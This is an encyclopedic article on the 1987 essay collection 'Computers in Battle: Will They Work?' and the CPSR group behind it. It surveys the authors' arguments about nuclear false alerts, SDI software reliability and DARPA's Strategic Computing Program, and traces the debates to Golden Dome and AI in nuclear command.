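# "Computers in Battle: Will They Work?", the 1987 book on military computing

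## The book, its authors and its reception

Bellin and Chapman's *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987) is a collection of eleven essays on the use of computers in weapons and war, published by Harcourt Brace Jovanovich, a large American commercial publisher. The contributors wrote about missile defence, the computers that warn of nuclear attack, artificial intelligence for the armed forces, and the dependence of computer science on military money. Most were critics of the Pentagon's plans.

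The book's main targets were two military programmes begun in the Reagan years. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which followed a speech by President Reagan in March 1983, was an effort to develop a partly space-based defence against nuclear missiles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military agency that paid for much early computer science, ran the Strategic Computing Program from 1983 to 1993 to develop machine intelligence and apply it to military systems.

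One of the editors and several of the authors came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US-based organisation of hardware designers, programmers and computing researchers.

### How CPSR began

CPSR grew out of an electronic mailing list. In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, an engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), sent colleagues an email about the danger of nuclear war and invited them to discuss it. Ornstein recalled in his memoir *Computing in the Middle Ages* (2002) that he had begun to fear for his life soon after Reagan's election. He thought that neither Reagan nor the Soviet leadership understood what nuclear weapons would do. A run of statements by Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, whom Ornstein misremembers as Secretary of Defense, finally moved him to write.

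Researchers from Stanford and other computer people nearby joined the discussion. Accounts date the group's founding to 1981, 1982 or 1983, and each year marks a step in its formation. The mailing list started in 1981. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, the group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, and early in 1983 it registered as a non-profit organisation, opened an office and started a newsletter.

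The founders of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) wanted to know what their profession could add to the disarmament movement. Their model was Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors. Computer scientists had no special authority on Soviet intentions, but they could speak as experts on the failings of computers, which the armed forces were increasingly using for warning and command. An early CPSR advertisement in the *San Jose Mercury News* warned that a computer failure, a human error or the two together could start a nuclear war by accident. Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR differed from other anti-nuclear groups by questioning the technology's reliability rather than the ethics of the arms race.

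CPSR was founded out of fear of nuclear war, and SDI and the Strategic Computing Program later gave the group something specific to oppose. *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, a 2013 notice from the Public Sphere Project, says that CPSR started in 1981 to question the Strategic Computing Program, but DARPA did not launch that programme until 1983.

The military was the largest source of money for computer science, and some CPSR members lost opportunities by criticising it, though the professional harm was modest. The organisers of a major computing conference in 1983 refused CPSR a booth. Members at PARC were better placed than most, because Xerox paid for their work and they felt little pressure to apply to DARPA. CPSR still grew, and Giampapa (1989), in *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, told an academic mailing list that it had 3,000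 members and chapters across the United States by April 1989. After the Cold War, membership fell and CPSR turned to privacy and civil liberties. It dissolved in 2013.

### The editors and the eleven chapters

Gary Chapman (1952–2010) was CPSR's first executive director, from 1985 to 1992. He had earlier served as a medic in the Army Special Forces. He wrote in the CPSR newsletter, "Automating our ignorance of how to cope with war will produce only more disaster," a line the Public Sphere Project preserved. His co-editor, David Bellin, was born in 1951 and has no chapter under his own name.

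The book has 362 numbered pages, and its bibliography takes up 27 of them. Thirteen people wrote the eleven chapters, which run in this order:

1. "Computers in Battle: A Human Overview", by Severo Ornstein, who had retired from PARC and spent the following years building up CPSR.
2. "A History of Computers and Weapons Systems", by Paul N. Edwards, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and later a well-known historian of computing.
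3. "The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons", by Gary Chapman.
4. "Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War", by Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. The subject is the computers in nuclear weapons systems. Borning published an article with the same title in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in the same year.
5. "Computers and the Strategic Defense Initiative", by Eric Roberts, a computer scientist who later became CPSR's president, and Steve Berlin of its Boston chapter, who toured the country with a CPSR slide show on the risks of computers in war.
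6. "The Strategic Computing Program", by Jonathan Jacky of the University of Washington. By his own description in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a web page that collects his writings of those years, Jacky gave a short history of DARPA, explained the politics of the programme and reported the quarrel over it.
7. "Computers in Weapons: The Limits of Confidence", by David Lorge Parnas, a software engineer. Parnas was at the University of Victoria in Canada when he resigned from a panel advising on SDI in June 1985.
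8. "Artificial Intelligence as Military Technology", by Tom Athanasiou, a writer on technology.
9. "High Technology and the Emerging Dual Economy", by Lenny Siegel, director of the Pacific Studies Center, a small research group in Silicon Valley, and John Markoff, a reporter at the *San Francisco Examiner*. They turned from the weapons to the economy around them.
10. "The Role of Military Funding in Academic Computer Science", by Clark Thomborson, an academic computer scientist. He had covered the same ground in the magazine *Computers and People* (1986) and, under the name Clark Thompson, in *Military direction of academic CS research*, an opinion piece.
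11. "Computers and War: Philosophical Reflections on Ends and Means", by John Ladd, a philosopher at Brown University.

Of the thirteen contributors, Ornstein, Chapman, Borning, Roberts and Berlin clearly belonged to CPSR. Jacky wrote for its newsletter, which is weaker evidence of membership. Parnas also wrote for the newsletter, and CPSR copied and sold his papers against SDI, but Finn and DuPont describe him as an ally who did not share all of the group's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research. There is no good evidence either way for the remaining six.

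It is less clear whether CPSR sponsored the book. Around the end of 1987, the *Bookshelf* column in the bulletin of Science for Peace, a Canadian peace group, listed it as "a publication of" CPSR, though the columnist got CPSR's name slightly wrong. Ornstein described it more loosely: "Several of us wrote a book". Library catalogues name only the editors and the commercial publisher. CPSR was plainly close to the book, since its paid director co-edited it and its founder wrote the opening piece. But this does not show that CPSR commissioned the essays, paid for them or endorsed what each author wrote. The contributors also included an ally with his own views, which is a reason not to read the whole book as a statement of CPSR policy.

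### Ornstein's overview and Edwards's history

Ornstein had spent much of his career on military-funded machines. In the 1950s he worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory on SAGE, a computerised air defence system. He later designed the hardware of the message-handling computers for the Arpanet, DARPA's forerunner of the internet. In his memoir, used here in place of the chapter, he summarises the case that CPSR made in public debate. Missiles leave very little time to respond, so a country that adopts launch-on-warning, firing its own missiles when sensors report an attack and before any enemy warhead has exploded, must leave much of the judgement to computers. CPSR argued that nobody should trust those computers because they have to be extremely complex.

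An opponent would attack the last step, since people trust complicated machines every day. But Ornstein's distrust came partly from practical experience. In 1980 he set out to build a program at PARC that would turn piano playing into a printed score. He decided not to let the computer work out the notation by itself because he had watched too many people fail at that sort of artificial intelligence. Instead, he and a student, John Maxwell, built a tool that let the musician guide the program and correct its guesses. This suggests why launch-on-warning worried him, since an officer with a few minutes to judge a missile warning can't correct a computer's wrong guess at leisure, as a composer can.

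The nearest substitute for Edwards's chapter is *The Closed World*, his history of Cold War computing, published about a decade later. In a passage read aloud in *The Cache Flush Episode 11*, a podcast from avdi.codes, he argued that military support for computer research was "rarely benign or disinterested". Universities and companies did most of the work, but military offices paid for it, tried out the first machines and then became the main customers. Edwards complained that historians had noticed the money but accepted the sponsors' public account of their motives without question, when practical military aims had steered the research. Finn and DuPont report that he also believed SDI and Strategic Computing completed research programmes whose essential aims dated from the 1950s.

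It is unclear how much of the later book's thesis was already in the 1987 chapter. The thesis is hard to reconcile with the account of another contributor, Jacky, who describes DARPA as a "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research" that turned militant and political in the 1980s. If Edwards is right, DARPA was much less benevolent before then than Jacky suggests. This affects the choice of remedy, because Jacky's history suggests returning to an earlier arrangement that Edwards considers part of the problem.

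### Three questions about military computers

Much of the book relies on two technical terms. A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do in every circumstance that may arise. *Reliability* is how dependably a system does what its users intend, including in cases its designers did not foresee.

Suppose a patient has to take a pill at 2:30 every morning and sets a phone alarm. The alarm program's specification is to ring when the clock reads 2:30. On the spring night when American clocks jump from two o'clock to three, the clock never reads 2:30, so the alarm doesn't ring and the patient misses the dose. The program has no bug, in the sense that it did what its specification required, but it was unreliable because the patient needed a pill every night and whoever wrote the specification forgot about the clock change. With a phone alarm, somebody notices the next morning and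 fixes it. Ornstein and two CPSR colleagues had made the general point about military systems in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, when they wrote that artificial intelligence, like any computer system, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations".

Three easily confused questions run through the essays, and the subtitle, *Will They Work?*, covers only one of them.

- Will the systems work? This is a question about how machines will behave in a real war.
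- Could anyone know that before a war? This is a question about evidence, and about what tests and simulations can establish. The title of Parnas's chapter, with its "limits of confidence", points here.
- Should anyone build them? Engineering alone cannot answer this one. It takes in the purposes of the weapons, which are Ladd's subject, and the effects of military money on universities and the economy.

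Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A missile defence might work the one time it was needed even if nobody could have had good grounds for expecting it to. A weapon might be proven reliable and still be one that a country should not have. And someone who expects a system to be unreliable may want it anyway, because they think an imperfect defence is better than none.

CPSR's members had argued from the start about whether to object that computerised weapons were wrong or that they were technically unworkable. Lucy Suchman, a researcher at PARC, led discussions of the question in 1982. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favoured the technical objection. An engineer who supported nuclear deterrence could accept it without changing politics, which made it attractive. Its weakness is that it lasts only as long as the technical problem does. An author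 who also thinks the weapon is wrong should give readers a separate argument for that.

### Reception

There is little evidence of how readers received the book. Newspapers or military and computing journals may well have reviewed it, but the only real evaluation that is easy to find comes from one of its authors.

The first notice of the book appeared on 28 October 1987 in the RISKS Digest's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems* (1987), an email bulletin on computer failures. A reader, Rodney Hoffman, announced "a brand new book of interest" and typed out the table of contents, but did not give an opinion of it. The subject was already a concern for the bulletin's readers. Another message in the same issue relayed a news story from Wyoming, where in January 1984 a faulty guidance system had made a nuclear missile appear to be preparing for launch, and a response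 team had parked an armoured vehicle on top of the silo. Science for Peace gave the book two sentences, the second of which pointed out Parnas's chapter.

In 1989 a reader of sci.military, a discussion group on the early network Usenet, asked for books on weapons that computers had improved. Jacky (1989) replied that *Computers in Battle* was the most comprehensive review then available, and added a joking disclaimer about the quality of the chapter he had written. He called the book "quite partisan", said it concentrated on planned weapons that its authors found dangerous or badly conceived, and warned that many in the group might find it too political and philosophical. The book described many existing weapons in outline but did not give in-depth technical descriptions of them.

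He praised the research and thought the bibliography was the best on the subject, noting that it included technical articles and partisan writing from other points of view. Borning's chapter alone had more than 140 references, which Borning and his colleagues had gathered over about five years. A contributor's praise is less trustworthy than his concessions, which he had no motive to invent, but readers can at least check the claim about the bibliography against the book.

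Later mentions are brief. Finn and DuPont cite the book once, in a note, as an example of CPSR's work on computers and nuclear war. Athanasiou's chapter appears in the reference list of at least one academic article, misdated to 1988. None of these writers assesses the essays or credits them with changing a decision, so their citations are not evidence that the book had influence. Ornstein gives the book one sentence in his memoir. He liked to think that CPSR as a whole had helped to limit SDI, but suspected that the programme's cost and repeated experimental failures had done far more.

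## Can a system be trusted before it has been used in war?

Alan Borning's chapter was about the computers that warn of nuclear attack and help to control nuclear weapons. This section uses his February 1987 article of the same title, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), in place of the chapter. Borning argued that nobody had good enough grounds for believing these computers wouldn't fail, though he did not try to prove that they would. He also argued that a machine whose failure could help to start a nuclear war has to meet a higher standard than any other.

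### The false alerts

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that runs the missile warning centre, and learned that it had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed Soviet land-based missiles on the way. Next a display in the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles. The duty controller in Nebraska ordered about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines, so the bombers could get away before any warheads landed.

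The senior duty officers at the three command posts conferred. They doubted the attack was real, because NORAD saw nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and each post was receiving different information. They cancelled the alert 3 minutes and 12 seconds after it began.

The fault was in the link between NORAD and the other posts. A NORAD computer constantly sent messages to test the link. These had the same form as a real attack message, but with a zero in the field for "missiles detected". When a chip failed, the computer began putting random digits in that field. The designers had not used any of the standard methods of error checking, which let a receiving computer detect a corrupted message. NORAD left the equipment as it was to see whether the fault would come back. Three days later it did, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

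Borning contrasted this hardware failure, made worse by bad design, with two earlier false alerts. On 9 November 1979, by his account, staff fed a tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that someone had mistakenly connected to the live warning system. Ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert. On 5 October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. That error came from the specification, which had been written without considering the moon, rather than from a broken part or an operator's mistake.

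The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that two of these explanations, "operator error" and "a failed chip", were partly guesses. The simulated attack in 1979 came from software that NORAD was testing, but nobody could later reproduce how it reached the live display. NORAD's commander did not know whether to blame a person, a computer or both. His staff had earlier asked for money for a separate test computer and been refused. After the June 1980 false alarm, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again.

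### Why a crisis would be different

Borning conceded that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. People had to judge each warning before anyone could act on it, and they had enough time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning. NORAD's procedures also required confirmation from an independent system. If satellites reported a launch, for example, radar had to detect the missiles in flight, and the two systems were very unlikely to give false alerts at once.

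These safeguards had worked in peacetime, but he worried that during a crisis officers would be less ready to blame the computer and unrelated events could seem to fit together. Events had seemed to fit together in this way one night in November 1956, when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising had already raised tensions. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

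The warning systems of the two superpowers could also set each other off. If Soviet sensors detected American bombers preparing to take off, Soviet commanders might raise their own alert, which American sensors would then report as a threat. Pentagon officials said that Soviet readiness had not visibly risen in June 1980, but they would not promise that the next false alert would pass without a chain reaction. Nobody could test for this danger safely, since a realistic test would need both sides on high alert at once.

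Launch-on-warning would remove much of the remaining protection. A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and American radar could detect it about halfway through its flight. A president who waited for radar confirmation would lose about half the available time. The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a limited version that would rely on several satellite sensors without waiting for radar. He calculated that random signals were extremely unlikely to imitate the launch code. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading, because a stray code was only one of many things that could go wrong, and the plan gave up confirmation by a second kind of sensor.

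Some planners thought a government would switch to launch-on-warning only in a crisis. Borning thought they were in effect admitting that they did not fully trust the warning system, while proposing to rely on it when caution mattered most.

Later evidence supports both his concession and his worry. The National Security Archive papers document a third, minor false alert in May 1980, and show that Brown expected more false alerts. He assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. But those safeguards were tested more severely in 1979 than the public knew. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, said that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was called in the night and told of 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates told the story second-hand,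 and NORAD officers said they had suspected a false warning almost from the start. If both accounts are right, the warning reached Brzezinski before NORAD's doubts did.

Borning could not establish whether Soviet warning systems had failed in the same way. One had failed this way in September 1983, but this became public only in the 1990s. Soviet satellites indicated five American missile launches, apparently because sunlight was reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and radar had not confirmed any. This happened weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations were very bad. Human judgement caught the error even then, which supports Brown's argument. But it depended on one officer with a few minutes to decide, and another officer might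 have passed the warning on.

### Parnas's case against SDI

A missile defence would leave people still less time. Borning put the deadline for attacking rising Soviet missiles at about 90 seconds after their launch was detected, so computers would have to do most of the battle management: combining sensor reports, assigning weapons to targets and directing the fight. When David Parnas resigned from the government's panel on that software, he submitted eight short essays with his letter. This section uses those essays, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985), in place of his chapter, "Computers in Weapons: The Limits of Confidence". Eric Roberts and Steve Berlin wrote a separate chapter on SDI, but the argument below is Parnas's.

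1. Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change these on the day of battle. Nobody could therefore write a specification that deserved trust.
2. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
3. The war would be too short for programmers to find and correct mistakes during it.
4. Large programs become dependable only through realistic testing and repair in use.
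5. So nobody could be confident that the defence would work when it was needed.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Parnas defended from experience. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to correct software, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He also argued that programs are harder to trust than bridges. In most traditional engineering, a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, so an engineer can infer the cases in between from a few tests. But a program can behave correctly on one input and absurdly on the next, and a large one has far too many possible states to test.

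These premises support only the claim that nobody could know the defence would work, not that it would fail. Parnas sometimes went further and wrote that such systems could not be built, but his argument doesn't establish that. It was still a serious objection to President Reagan's plan to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", because a government that can't tell whether its defence works has no good reason to give up its missiles.

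A calculation made for this report illustrates how much testing would be needed. Suppose a defence has a 1% chance of failing in any one battle. Its chance of getting through 10 independent trials without failing is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so 10 successes would do little to distinguish a 1% failure rate from one near zero. The chance of a clean record first drops below 5% at 299 trials, so it takes about 300 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. SDI could not have had even one full trial. Strictly speaking, a major change to the software would also restart the count.

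### The defenders' replies

In autumn 1985 the Boston chapter of CPSR recorded a debate at MIT on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. According to Bowyer, in *Video Review*, Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, argued against the programme. Weizenbaum said that programmers could not write software for a system whose specification nobody could know in advance. Charles Seitz replied that the answer depended heavily on how designers arranged the system, and Danny Cohen suggested that the software's great size might even be an advantage.

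Both men belonged to the panel that Parnas had left. Its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), conceded that there could be no full-scale test short of war. But the group pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many of a large force would hit, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. The group wanted a defence whose parts would also fail independently. It would consist of many battle groups, each able to fight with little help from the others, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the whole would perform. Tight coordination between the groups would avoid wasting two shots on one target, but the panel found that it improved performance by only about 20%, and thought simpler software was worth that loss.

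This was the best technical answer to Parnas, and it bears directly on his second premise. It works only if the battle groups fail independently. Borning, drawing on Parnas, replied that each group would still need to perform all the functions of the full system, and that the groups would affect one another. The debris and noise from one group's kill could confuse another's sensors. And if every group ran the same program, a mistaken assumption about Soviet decoys would defeat all of them at once, however little they communicated.

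Defenders also put more faith in simulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper from a conservative think tank, argued that exercises could show how the software would behave because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. It favoured Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer. Halpern later criticised Parnas's general view of software in *The New Atlantis*, arguing that programs are unusually easy to test and repair because the same input under the same conditions always produces the same output. Both points have merit, but simulations contain only the attacks that their designers have imagined. NORAD's 1960 software could have passed any number of simulated attacks and still reported the moon as a missile attack.

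Other supporters argued that a defence could be worth having without being trustworthy. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985) that complete protection would be great and partial protection would be good. He believed that if the physics allowed a defence, programmers could write and verify the software, though with difficulty. But he also said that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps nobody could be sure of it. This is close to Parnas's conclusion, but McCarthy found it reassuring, because a Soviet leader who was unsure whether the defence worked would have less reason to attack before the Americans finished it.

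The Eastport group likewise did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, but thought they would make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Parnas's argument is much weaker against this modest goal than against Reagan's. By the same arithmetic as before, five trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that a defence fails less than half the time, but the trials would have to be realistic. A partial defence could also do harm. SDI's director suggested putting important parts of it under automatic control only during a crisis, to avoid accidents in peacetime. Borning objected, as he did to launch-on-warning, that a crisis was the worst time for an accidental activation, which might trigger alerts on both sides.

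### What Congress's analysts concluded

Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study the missile defence software. The agency's report, *SDI* (1988), judged that there was a "significant probability" that the first time the defence was used in a real war, it would suffer a catastrophic failure, defined as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance. The report observed that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after long use and many corrections, and that no existing system was a good model for a full missile defence. It expected software engineering to improve too slowly to change this much. SDI officials answered that the problems were manageable, and that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without complete tests.

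The analysts used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously, and they gave no figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* overstated the finding by reporting that the system would "likely" fail, and the Heritage Foundation rightly corrected it. Parnas and Seitz both sat on the study's advisory panel, which did not have to endorse the result. The analysts agreed with Parnas that confidence could not be achieved for the foreseeable future, but they did not find that the software was impossible to write.

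### What a proof can settle

McCarthy hoped that computer-checked proofs would help. Such a proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, and a second program checks every step. In 1985 Parnas doubted this would work, because the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines and he distrusted long proofs that only their authors would read. Both objections are now much weaker. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with roughly 8,700 lines of code. A proof checker also applies the same checks to every step, however long the proof is.

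The false alerts show where such a proof would help. After the confusion of 1979, NORAD could have required a proof that test data can never reach the live display. Borning mentioned that engineers were already using similar proofs to show that secret information could not leak within a computer. Before June 1980, the designers could have required that no single failed chip produce a false missile count undetected. Anyone who tried to prove that would have discovered the missing error checks.

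A proof of correctness would not have prevented the 1960 false alarm, because the program met its specification and the specification did not account for the moon. For this reason Borning thought "proof of correctness" a misleading name, since such a proof compares one formal description with another and cannot show that either matches the world. A proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware, and hardware can break. SDI faced a harder problem, because the Soviet Union would have been looking for whatever the specification had left out.

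### From SDI to Golden Dome

The United States never built SDI, as Jacky notes, so no battle ever showed whether it would work. The Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In May 2025, President Trump revived the idea of interceptors in orbit when he announced Golden Dome, a national missile defence. It might need thousands of them, and Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, wrote that the constellation did not yet exist.

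Golden Dome's declared purpose seems narrower than that of Reagan's missile defence programme. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against attempts to kill the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states. That is closer to the limited defence the Eastport group had in mind. A limited defence can tolerate more failures, but Golden Dome would still face its first real attack without a full rehearsal.

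In late 2026 the immediate obstacle to Golden Dome is money. The general in charge warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). In November a Republican-led committee drafted a bill that would sharply cut the administration's $17 billion request (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director said that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

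### AI in nuclear command

By late 2026, no nuclear-armed state had announced that it would let artificial intelligence decide on a launch. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this was a political statement and not a treaty. The same autumn, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help commanders handle information but must never make the decision for them.

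Borning would probably have asked about the information behind the decision. In 1987 the armed forces were already starting to use computers to merge reports from many sensors, because there was too much data for people to combine by hand. He warned that as the data grew and the deadlines shortened, people would have less and less time to check the computers' output. The officers of June 1980 recognised a false alert partly because their screens showed conflicting information. If an AI system had reconciled the reports before anyone saw them, the officers would still have made the decision, but they would not have seen that conflict.

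## Artificial intelligence on the battlefield

In 1960, NORAD's computers falsely reported an attack because their programmers had not accounted for the moon. DARPA saw a similar weakness in battlefield computers, and in October 1983 it proposed to fix it with artificial intelligence (AI). Jonathan Jacky's chapter covers the resulting Strategic Computing Program. Tom Athanasiou and Gary Chapman discussed related topics in theirs.

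### DARPA's plan

The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), gave the example of an automatic aircraft-tracking radar that had failed in a recent war. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent planes in groups of four, which split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Engineers at home took several days to work out a fix and fly the new software to the front.

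DARPA argued that faster weapons were making armed forces depend on computers just as war was becoming harder to predict. It considered existing computers too inflexible to cope, and put much of its hope in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One rule might be that if an engine is losing power and the fuel valve hasn't moved, the valve is probably stuck. DARPA expected that people could change such rules quickly when the enemy changed tactics.

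It chose three applications, one for each of the main services:

- The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could scout up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h, and report what it found.
- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", which would monitor the aircraft, advise on tactics and take spoken orders in a cockpit as loud as 115 decibels.
- The Navy would get a battle management system for a carrier group. It would suggest what the enemy intended, propose responses and simulate how each might turn out. Once the commander had chosen one, it would write the orders.

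DARPA arranged the rest of the programme in layers beneath these applications. The applications needed machines that could see, understand language and reason. Those abilities required much faster computers, often with many processors working at once, and the computers required better chips. The bottom layer was the networks and equipment that researchers would share. DARPA expected the applications to "pull" the research by giving researchers hard problems with deadlines.

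By fiscal year 1986, for example, a program was to recognise 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise. By 1992, a program was to recognise sentences from any speaker, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a vision system was to carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings. Researchers were far from these goals. In one university experiment, a robot cart needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. At that rate, a 50 km trip would have taken about 17 months. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

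None of the three applications had to be an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The land vehicle was a scout, and the Navy's commander would still choose what to do. But DARPA also listed weapons delivery among the possible jobs for land vehicles and imagined "completely autonomous" vehicles on distant attack missions. Critics who saw the programme as a step towards such weapons therefore had some basis in DARPA's own plans.

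### Jacky's account of the programme

Jacky later wrote that his chapter explained DARPA's central role in launching American computer science. DARPA's turn to weapons in the 1980s was less sudden than his description suggests. The Good Science Project, an American science-policy group, points out that an earlier director, George Heilmeier, had already demanded in the 1970s that the agency's work be more directly useful to the military.

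In 1983 the pressure came partly from Congress. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund a broad range of research and let applications emerge from it. He thought it was foolish to promise particular machines by particular dates. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought politicians would fund only things they could picture. Cooper won, and DARPA centred its pitch on the three applications.

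Jacky's chapter also reported the "wide-eyed claims and predictions" that people were making for AI. Other records of the time contain many similar claims. Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), reports that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". At a Senate hearing on missile defence in April 1984, Senator Joseph Biden asked Cooper what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

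Jacky was harshest on the computer scientists who defended the programme, whom he accused of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". He thought the Defense Department's replies to critics were bluster. Motives are hard to prove, but Roland and Shiman found some support for his accusation. Cooper admitted that he had used fear of Japanese computing to win over Congress, although he and Kahn had visited Japan and thought it was far behind. A participant at a 1985 conference said the programme was already a success because "we've got the money".

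These are examples of salesmanship, and they don't show that a particular scientist answered a critic dishonestly. Kahn sincerely believed in the basic research. But the programme meant different things to different people, so a researcher could defend it as basic science while Congress was paying for military machines. Supporters and critics could easily end up arguing about different things.

### Three claims about battlefield AI

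Someone who said that AI did not belong on the battlefield could mean any of three things:

- **The AI of the 1980s could not do these jobs.** This needs evidence about the machines of the day, and better machines can make it false.
- **No AI could ever do them.** This needs an argument about computers in general. A list of failures isn't enough.
- **A machine that could do them should still not decide whom to kill.** This needs a moral argument, because it grants that the machine is competent.

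Jacky attacked predictions of what AI would soon do. His description does not imply that no machine could ever do those things.

CPSR's own assessment went further. Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman published it in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted it. They said they had no quarrel with the basic research, or with military projects as such. They objected to relying on automated decisions in critical situations, and their argument ran roughly as follows:

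1. War is unpredictable, as DARPA itself stressed.
2. People handle surprises with common sense, which draws on experience in ways nobody can list in advance. Someone giving a friend directions doesn't explain what to do about every fallen tree or flat tyre.
3. Programmers therefore cannot write common sense down as rules.
4. So an unexpected event is liable to make an AI system do something badly wrong, and in a fast war people may have no time to correct it.

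This was a strong argument against expert systems, which consisted of written rules. But the three authors also wrote that any computer system, with or without AI, could respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. That is close to the second claim, and their argument doesn't fully support it. The argument applies to machines whose knowledge people have to write down, but a machine might be able to acquire that knowledge in another way. A limited machine also isn't necessarily worse than a soldier, since soldiers misjudge surprises too.

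Ornstein, Smith and Suchman partly accepted this last point. They thought that reliable decisions might be impossible in some circumstances, "with computers or with humans". They concluded that the danger was a political problem that smarter weapons would not solve.

Chapman made a similar point in his remark about "automating our ignorance" of how to cope with war. He seems to have thought that people had no good answer to war to give a machine. But one sentence from a newsletter isn't enough to show which of the three claims his chapter defended, and Athanasiou's title gives only his subject.

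None of this establishes the third claim. CPSR wanted people to stay involved because people had judgement that computers lacked, which is a technical objection rather than a moral one.

### The case for the programme

Supporters could answer that people were already failing to cope. DARPA described pilots who had to make life-or-death decisions while overwhelmed by incoming data and dozens of switches. Taking away the computer would not give such a pilot time to think. CPSR's best examples of common sense were officers who recognised false missile warnings while checking a machine's output, and DARPA's plan for the carrier group also kept a commander to check the computer's output.

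The programme also had a defender at Xerox PARC, where CPSR's Suchman worked. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher there, reviewed it in *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* five months after CPSR's piece, and judged it flawed but "basically sound". He also noted that DARPA had always spent most of its budget on weapons and aerospace, and only about 10% on computer science.

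The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. A research programme can be sound even if nobody should trust its products in a nuclear crisis, and CPSR had said that it was not disputing the research. The disagreement was over whether DARPA could pay for the research by promising systems for military decision-making without also encouraging people to rely on those systems.

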